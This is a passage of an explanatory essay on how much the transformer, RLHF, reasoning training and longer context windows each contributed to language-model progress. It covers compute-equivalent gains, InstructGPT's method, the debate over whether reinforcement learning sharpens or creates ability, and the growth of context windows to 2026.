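| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| MoE | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The base Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics cards, and the big model in three and a half days. In translation into German, the base model beat GNMT with a seventh of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain over that system was at least 7. In translation into French, the base model scored below all three rival systems, but the big model beat them with about a fifth of the compute or less.

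ConvS2S, which appeared a few weeks before the transformer, already combined attention with parallel training. It lacked the transformer's short path between distant words, because a signal had to cross more layers the further apart the words were. The base transformer beat it by about two BLEU points on English-to-German translation with a third of the compute, so parallel training can't have been the transformer's whole advantage.

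Translation quality did not leap in 2017 either. On the same French test, the 2014 attention model scored 28.45 after its longer training, and GNMT reached 39.9 two years later. The big transformer scored only 1.2 points higher than the best earlier single model. These scores are only roughly comparable because the systems used different training data and the later ones split rare words into pieces, which removed most of the unknown-word problem. Even so, recurrent systems with attention gained far more in those two years than the transformer added.

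### The first estimate: seven times the compute

The transformer's value for language modelling in general is harder to measure, because researchers changed many other things at the same time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early estimate, based on published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted an equation for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls as models and datasets grow, and also with the calendar year, which stands in for better algorithms.

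To isolate the transformer's effect, one study added a term to its statistical model that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction. Loss falls so slowly with compute that achieving the same reduction without the transformer would take about 7.2 times as much compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

On a logarithmic scale, a sevenfold gain is about 20% of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. The confidence interval runs from a little over one year to nearly four, based on an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months. That rate is an average over the whole period. Algorithms seem to have improved more slowly before 2017, so the gain would equal more years of progress at the earlier rate.

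Ho and colleagues also cite a comparison in which a transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 translation model. The older model had no attention, so that figure reflects three years of improvements, not just the transformer.

An important weakness of the sevenfold estimate is that it assumes the transformer reduces loss by a fixed proportion, which leaves little room for its advantage to grow with scale. The estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10<sup>22</sup> training operations to 7.2 at 10<sup>25</sup>. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the effect of scale could change over time, and some of them fitted the data nearly as well, so published results alone could not settle whether the advantage grows with scale.

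Compute-equivalent gains also count operations rather than hours, so they leave out faster training, which was a main reason for removing recurrence. A network that trains in parallel may use as many operations as a recurrent one and still finish much sooner, because it makes fuller use of the chips. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the transformer may also have made it practical to use so much more compute.

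### Experiments at different scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained the competing designs themselves. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one refinement at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) to before each block cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the weights cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way to mark word positions by 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17.

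Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. For all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four refinements made since 2017, the product is 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. Removing one part from a finished system can also make the other parts work less well, so an ablation exaggerates what the part added when it was new.

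They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 20.5 and 29 million parameters, on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) separately for each design. For both designs, the loss *L* followed a power law in training compute *C*:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable, and *A* is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If we set the two losses equal, the LSTM needs a multiple of the transformer's compute that grows as

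*C*<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup> ≈ *C*<sup>0.39</sup>

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. This ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, and the fitted lines imply that it was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Unlike the transformer itself, the later refinements are not strongly scale-dependent improvements. A transformer without four of them had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern version.

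The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's team had based its advice on small models and had not counted all of their parameters.

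According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this correction saves almost no compute at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a factor of 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, their figure for leading models in 2023. The mistake wasted little compute at the scales where researchers had tested the rule. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an essay that builds on these results, gives this as one probable reason the correction took so long.

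At the compute level of 2023, the gains over an LSTM divide as follows. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The combined share of the two scale-dependent changes varies with scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the study's first version, puts it at 91% for the larger training runs of 2025.

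The large multipliers are much less certain than the ranking. The biggest test models used roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines tens of thousands of times beyond the data. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the tests used passages of only 128 tokens (word pieces), which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from its short paths between distant words.

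The experiments compare both designs under similar conditions, so on balance they are better evidence that the gap widens with scale than the earlier sevenfold estimate is. They are much weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap at 2023 scale.

### Why small tests can miss a component

Laboratories usually test new ideas on small models because large training runs are too expensive to risk. These tests miss or greatly underestimate improvements that grow with scale. The corrected balance of model size and data would have looked worthless at 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The transformer looked useful in small tests, but they gave little hint of a 352-fold gain.

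The error can even change sign. If we extend the fitted lines for the LSTM and the transformer to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at around 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. The crossing lies far below the range of the experiments, so its position is only a rough guess. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some future methods may also reduce performance in small models and improve it in large ones. A researcher could spot such a method by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes, though the slopes are hard to measure precisely.

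Scale dependence can also make the one-time gain from a single invention look like years of steady algorithmic progress. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of one fixed design would appear to improve in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer design.

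### Could somebody have invented it in 2015?

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and to carry information across long texts. Patel, a podcaster, uses the case to suggest that AI systems good at connecting known ideas could speed up AI research.

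The dates give the argument some support. Attention was available from 2014. In 2016, a team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's inventors, published a sentence-comparison model that used attention without recurrence. Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrent networks entirely with self-attention.

Hardware wouldn't have prevented it either. Vaswani and colleagues rate their graphics cards at 9.5 trillion operations a second and the older K40, which was on sale well before 2015, at 3.7 trillion. At those speeds, eight K40s would have trained the base model in about 31 hours and the big model in nine days. The benefit would probably have been visible too. If the leading models of 2015 used about a seventeenth as much compute as those of 2017, the same scaling fits still imply a 25- to 30-fold gap.

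Two years may be a slight overestimate, however. The transformer also depends on residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and on layer normalisation. Researchers published the first in December 2015 and the second in July 2016, so an inventor in mid-2015 would have had to invent both or find substitutes. Nobody has shown how well a transformer built only from the parts available then would have trained.

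The development of the transformer looks more direct in hindsight than it was. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the design step by step from very simple language models, partly because existing explanations leave readers puzzled about where it came from. Such a derivation follows only the route that worked. In 2016 and 2017, several groups were trying to remove the same sequential bottleneck, and the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S all used convolution for this. The groups knew what the missing component had to do, but choosing between convolution and self-attention required building and training both.

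## What did RLHF and reasoning training add to models that already existed?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. With a few examples in the prompt, or none, GPT-3 could perform tasks it had not been specifically trained for. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth of the size, mostly lacked this ability.

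But GPT-3 only continued text, and on the web a request is often followed by something other than an answer. Given a prompt in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Given a question about what a certain list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. It answered the code question in about half of its attempts, so it had the ability, but users couldn't rely on it.

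### How RLHF works

Both examples come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who tuned GPT-3 in three steps and called the result InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to a wide range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses by ordinary training. This dataset of demonstrations had about 13,000 prompts.

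Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the models. Nine responses give 36 pairs. A separate network with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give any response a score *r*. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

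The function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first response. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The model's predictions matched the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another.

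In the last step, the tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*))

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sub>0</sub> is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalises drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response becomes 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 4.6β. Without the penalty, the model would move towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

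Tuning also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the last step, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

Little of InstructGPT's method was new. In 2017, researchers had used human feedback to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and they had since used it to tune language models to summarise text. InstructGPT applied the method to almost any request a customer might make. GPT-3's users rarely wrote their prompts as instructions, so contractors had to write the first examples.

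### A small model beats a large one

Contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger one had taken about 135 times as much compute. Tuning therefore produced a compute-equivalent gain above 100, as measured by contractors' preferences. The gain was below 1 on the reading and translation tests where tuning lowered the scores.

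The preference also depends on how people used the old model. At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples, the figure fell to 71%. In odds, that is a fall from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, so a good prompt could supply a fair part of what GPT-3 lacked. (Two of the researchers spent an hour each searching for the best prompt, which few customers would have done.)

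Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences to those who had, so the model had not simply learned its trainers' tastes. But all the contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, and some of the habits they rewarded had drawbacks as well as benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility. The model also offered several theories when a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, rather than rejecting the false premise.

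Tuning the largest model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The version trained only on demonstrations took 4.9.

InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and explain code, even though more than 96% of its tuning data was in English. GPT-3 could do these things too if a user worked hard enough on the prompt. RLHF seems mainly to have taught the model to respond to requests, using abilities it had mostly gained in pretraining.

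### Was ChatGPT's success due to its training?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over a million people signed up within a week. It used much the same training method as InstructGPT, which customers had been using since before the research paper appeared that March. Only about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data were chat. Customers used InstructGPT through a programming interface or a web page for developers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT for free by typing into a text box.

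If RLHF alone had caused the sensation around ChatGPT, the sensation should have come at least eight months earlier. This suggests that the interface and free access explain the timing. However, ChatGPT also had a newer base model and extra training on dialogues, and nobody has run an experiment that would separate these causes, such as releasing a free chat window on top of an untuned GPT-3. Such a product would often have answered a question with more questions, and the public probably wouldn't have put up with that for long. The training and the interface seem to have complemented each other, since RLHF made the model worth talking to and the chat window let people try it.

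### Rewarding correct answers

RLHF rewards answers that people like, so it can reward a wrong solution to a mathematics problem if it looks convincing. For some tasks, a computer can check the answer instead, by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing such checks, on problems that a model solves by writing out its work at length.

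*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the earlier work that led to reasoning training. In 2021, researchers trained a verifier to pick the best of many candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. In 2022, others showed that large models do better when a prompt leads them to write intermediate steps, and that taking the most common answer from several attempts helps further. STaR, a method from the same year, trained a model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer.

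The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning directly, without any demonstrations. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (R1 itself had further training to make its answers readable and more useful for general tasks.) For each question the model wrote 16 responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long. A response earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but none for reasoning in any particular way. The training algorithm then compared each reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with the others for the same question:

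*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

The update makes every token of that response more likely if *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows the values when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct responses out of 16 | *A* for a correct response | *A* for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
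| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Reasoning training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a question it never solves, because every response gets the same reward. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 contains a success. Reasoning training therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. That may be why it arrived years after GPT-3, though nobody seems to have tried the modern recipe on a model from 2020.

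### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The main test was the AIME, a math contest for strong American high school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the following scores, with one attempt per problem, for o1 and for GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
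| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Graduate-level biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

(In the main text of the announcement, GPT-4o's score on the AIME is 12%.) The gain was 33 points in physics but less than 8 in biology, as expected if reasoning at length helps most with calculation and least with recall. On some ordinary writing tasks, people did not prefer the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o.

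OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek's paper still appeared in January 2025, about four months after o1 was announced, and another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, came out the same month. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of its reinforcement learning to 77.9% at the end, according to the revised paper. This comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's because both scores come from the same model during one training run. When the model answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

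Progress inside the laboratories was more gradual than the one-day leap from 12% to 74% that the public saw. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as the company used more compute for training or let the model work for longer, and o1-preview scored 44.6%. General capability indices also began to rise faster after o1. In DeepSeek's run, scores and response lengths both jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 updates, when the engineers doubled the maximum response length. The missing component for the last part of the run had been permission to write longer responses.

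This training also used far fewer tokens than pretraining. Even if every response had reached the maximum length, the run would have produced about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain the base model. Generating a token and then training on it takes more compute than training alone, but the total would still be a few per cent of the pretraining compute.

### Did the training create the ability?

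*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute will unlock it. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from abilities the pretrained model already had. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) calls the two positions the sharpening view, that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, and the creation view, that it can also build new ones.

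*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most influential case for sharpening. It compares models before and after reasoning training by their pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 92% when *p* is 1% and *k* is 256.

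Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 54% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model still solves only six.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained version solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base version overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems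 solved within 256 attempts.

Some of the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 clear cases from the AIME, at least one solution used sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a program has to pass every test. They also calculated that the base model was quite likely to produce the kind of solution the trained model gave, but they checked only two problems.

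The test can detect new ability. After distillation, which means training on the written solutions of a much stronger model, a small model beat its base version however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would also add new ability.

### How small the changes can be

Later experiments show that small changes to a model's behaviour can produce most of the gain from reasoning training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with 4 billion parameters to a version of it with reasoning training. The training had raised the success rate per attempt on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's most likely one. These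 replacements occurred at only 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the gain.

Forcing the base model to start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The word probably works like the prompt for GPT-3 and leads the model into a kind of text in which somebody works a problem through carefully. The later replacements contributed more, and they could not be reproduced by simple rules such as inserting "Wait" or by sampling methods that merely favour the base model's most likely responses. So the sharpening was selective, and the trained model had learned something about which choices matter.

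*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But the paper also has evidence that training adds new ability. In another experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when the grading ignored answer format.

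### The case for creation

The most common reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training needs to run longer. ProRL argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve in a very large number of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs in which models got almost no reward for a long time and then improved abruptly, so a researcher who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that the training did nothing. The pattern appeared in two model families and on several kinds of programming task.

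*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks only the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts, and finds that some became solvable during training. It attributes the overall decline at 256 attempts to training too much on problems that the model can already solve. The finding that some problems became solvable needs some caution, because the same base model would also solve some of them in a second set of 256 attempts. A problem that it solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

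It is often uncertain what a base model has seen in training, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built one from scratch for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than that. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

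The model developed valid shortcuts, single moves that combined several rules and had never appeared in pretraining. These shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary moves by about iteration 12,500. A simpler method, which trained the model only to imitate its own successes, improved faster at first but then stalled, partly because the model also copied invalid moves that happened to occur in successful attempts.

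This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that weren't in the training data. However, the problems were hard only because of the length limit, and a base model with a higher limit might have solved some of them the slow way. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the starting version rarely produced in 1,024.

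The evidence for agents, which take many steps and use tools, also leans towards creation, but it is thinner. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after training than its base model did in sixteen. But Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a comparison that stops at sixteen can't rule out sharpening. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which agents exceeded the limits of their base model.

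Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These results are compatible, since a model could acquire new ways of reasoning without getting better at detecting its own arithmetic errors.

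### It depends on the base model

The newest work suggests that the two camps had been generalising from different starting points. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring, before any reinforcement learning, whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step of a solution when given that step separately.

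If a model can already do each step of a task and combine them, reinforcement learning will strengthen those abilities. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training before reinforcement learning can do much. A model may also be able to do every step but never combine them. Qu tested this case on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. After training on a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

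*Select and Improve* (2026) reports much the same for chains of algebra problems. After a model had seen two-part chains in earlier training, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, had found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine two known functions without any such examples. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the model sometimes happened to produce the right combination in Yuan's experiment but didn't in the algebra one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) states that whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities "is not a property of RL".

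Current evidence suggests that short reasoning training on mathematics mostly draws out solutions the base model could already find. Longer training on harder problems can also create new combinations of existing skills, provided the model occasionally succeeds during training. Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, and the largest training runs of 2026 may have added more.

### Why it matters for predicting capabilities

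Post-training can bring out ability already in a model quickly and with little compute. InstructGPT's tuning took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and rivals matched o1 within months. Pretraining takes most of the compute, and anyone who has a pretrained model's weights can add this training later. Each larger base model may have more unused ability for the right post-training to bring out. A safety test of the current model can miss this ability, which is an argument for leaving a margin for later gains.

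Researchers can look for such potential in advance by letting the base model try a task hundreds of times and checking whether it ever succeeds. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model solved 30% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts, compared with the trained model's 19% on a single attempt. Somebody with a reliable checker could have reached 30% without further training by running the base model 16 times on each problem. Both this method and reasoning training work only where a computer can recognise success.

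One success in 256 attempts is of little use when nothing can check which attempt succeeded, or when failed attempts have consequences. A program that breaks into a computer network once in 256 attempts will probably set off an alarm before it succeeds. For such tasks, making a rare success dependable greatly changes what the system can do, even if training only sharpened abilities the model already had.

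A newly created ability should take more training, but it may appear with less warning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training on tasks of mixed length, that large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus with almost no reward, each followed by a rapid rise to mastery. Repeated attempts at the whole task would reveal almost nothing during a plateau. Testing the steps separately, as Qu proposes, could at least show that a model has all the component skills.

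## Did long context arrive at once or by degrees?

GPT-3 could not have written answers as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, because its context window was only 2,048 tokens. A model's context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including its own output. By late 2026 the leading models had windows of about a million tokens.

### Why long texts were expensive

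A transformer language model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each attention head of each layer. The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, to reuse them for every new token it writes. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The table shows the memory and arithmetic needed for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. If every layer uses full attention and each number takes two bytes, each token adds 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 4.7 megabytes, to the cache. The last column compares the arithmetic for attention with that for the model's weights when the model processes the whole text once.

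| Length in tokens | Comparisons per head and layer | Key-value cache | Attention arithmetic relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 million | 9.4 GB | 1% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 472 GB | 67% |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 4.7 TB | 670% |

At 2,000 tokens, the quadratic growth in attention's computation hardly mattered. As contexts grew longer, memory became a problem before computation did. For one model with 350 gigabytes of weights, the cache for a single user's text would outgrow the weights at around 74,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache would fill nearly 60 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

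### The parts that lifted the limit

Ordinary attention software also wrote the scores for all pairs of tokens to memory before applying softmax. For 100,000 tokens, the table of scores has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes per attention head. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the keys and values in small blocks, keeps running totals and discards each block's scores.

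In the earlier example, "the dog barked", the three exponentials were 1, 7.39 and 2.72. After "the" and "dog", the running total is 8.39 and the weighted sum of the values is (10, 73.9). Adding "barked" raises the total to 11.11 and the sum to (23.6, 87.5). Dividing the sum by the total gives (2.1, 7.9), the same answer as before. FlashAttention is therefore exact, and it needs far less memory. The number of comparisons stays the same, so Rickard is wrong to say in *The Context Length Observation* that it also makes the computation linear.

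Running totals also let engineers split one text across many chips. Each chip holds a stretch of the text and updates its own totals as the chips pass blocks of keys and values to one another. According to the software vendor CallSphere, the maximum text length grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the text's length, so processing twice the text on twice as many chips takes about twice as long.

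Two other changes shrink the cache. GPT-3 has 96 attention heads per layer, each with its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. If GPT-3's heads shared eight sets per layer, the cache for a million tokens would fall from 4.7 terabytes to 393 gigabytes. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve that.

Some designs also make fewer comparisons. The primer *Gemma 4* explains that Google's open model Gemma 4 mixes full attention layers with local ones, in which each token attends only to nearby tokens. For a million-token text, a local layer limited to the last 1,000 tokens would need about a billion comparisons per head, while a full layer needs 500 billion. Making half the layers local therefore saves only about half the comparisons.

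Position encodings also needed work. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that their attention score reflects the distance between the two tokens. If a model is trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, some of the angles at position 16,000 fall outside the range covered in training. Dividing every position by four brings the angles back into that range, but it also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. A refinement called YaRN mainly stretches the slow rotations, which track long distances, and leaves the fast ones unchanged.

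Finally, models needed training on long texts, which are scarce. Most documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens, according to Rickard. Developers therefore usually pretrain on short passages and then train more briefly on longer ones, as Meta did for a version of its programming model Code Llama with a 16,000-token window.

These parts complement each other. Without a smaller cache, a long text would still be too big for memory, even with FlashAttention. A model with plenty of memory but no training on long texts could accept a whole book but make poor use of it.

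### From 512 tokens to a million

The table shows how the context window grew. The software company Meibel gives the figures for 2018 and 2019, and Dataku's *Every major LLM's context window, charted over time* gives those from GPT-3 to the standard GPT-4. Most of the others up to 2025 come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Longest available | 512 |
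| 2019 | Longest available | 1,024 |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, standard version | 8,192 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, early testing | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
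| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon | about 1 million |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4 million |

Up to 2025, no single step multiplied the longest context window by more than five. The window doubled only three times between 2018 and ChatGPT's release, but about eight times in the next 15 months, up to the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

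Some users saw a much bigger leap than the table suggests. Google's window went from 32,000 tokens to a million in one release. The team had planned for 128,000, according to Google's *What is a long context window?*, and had already tested 10 million in research.

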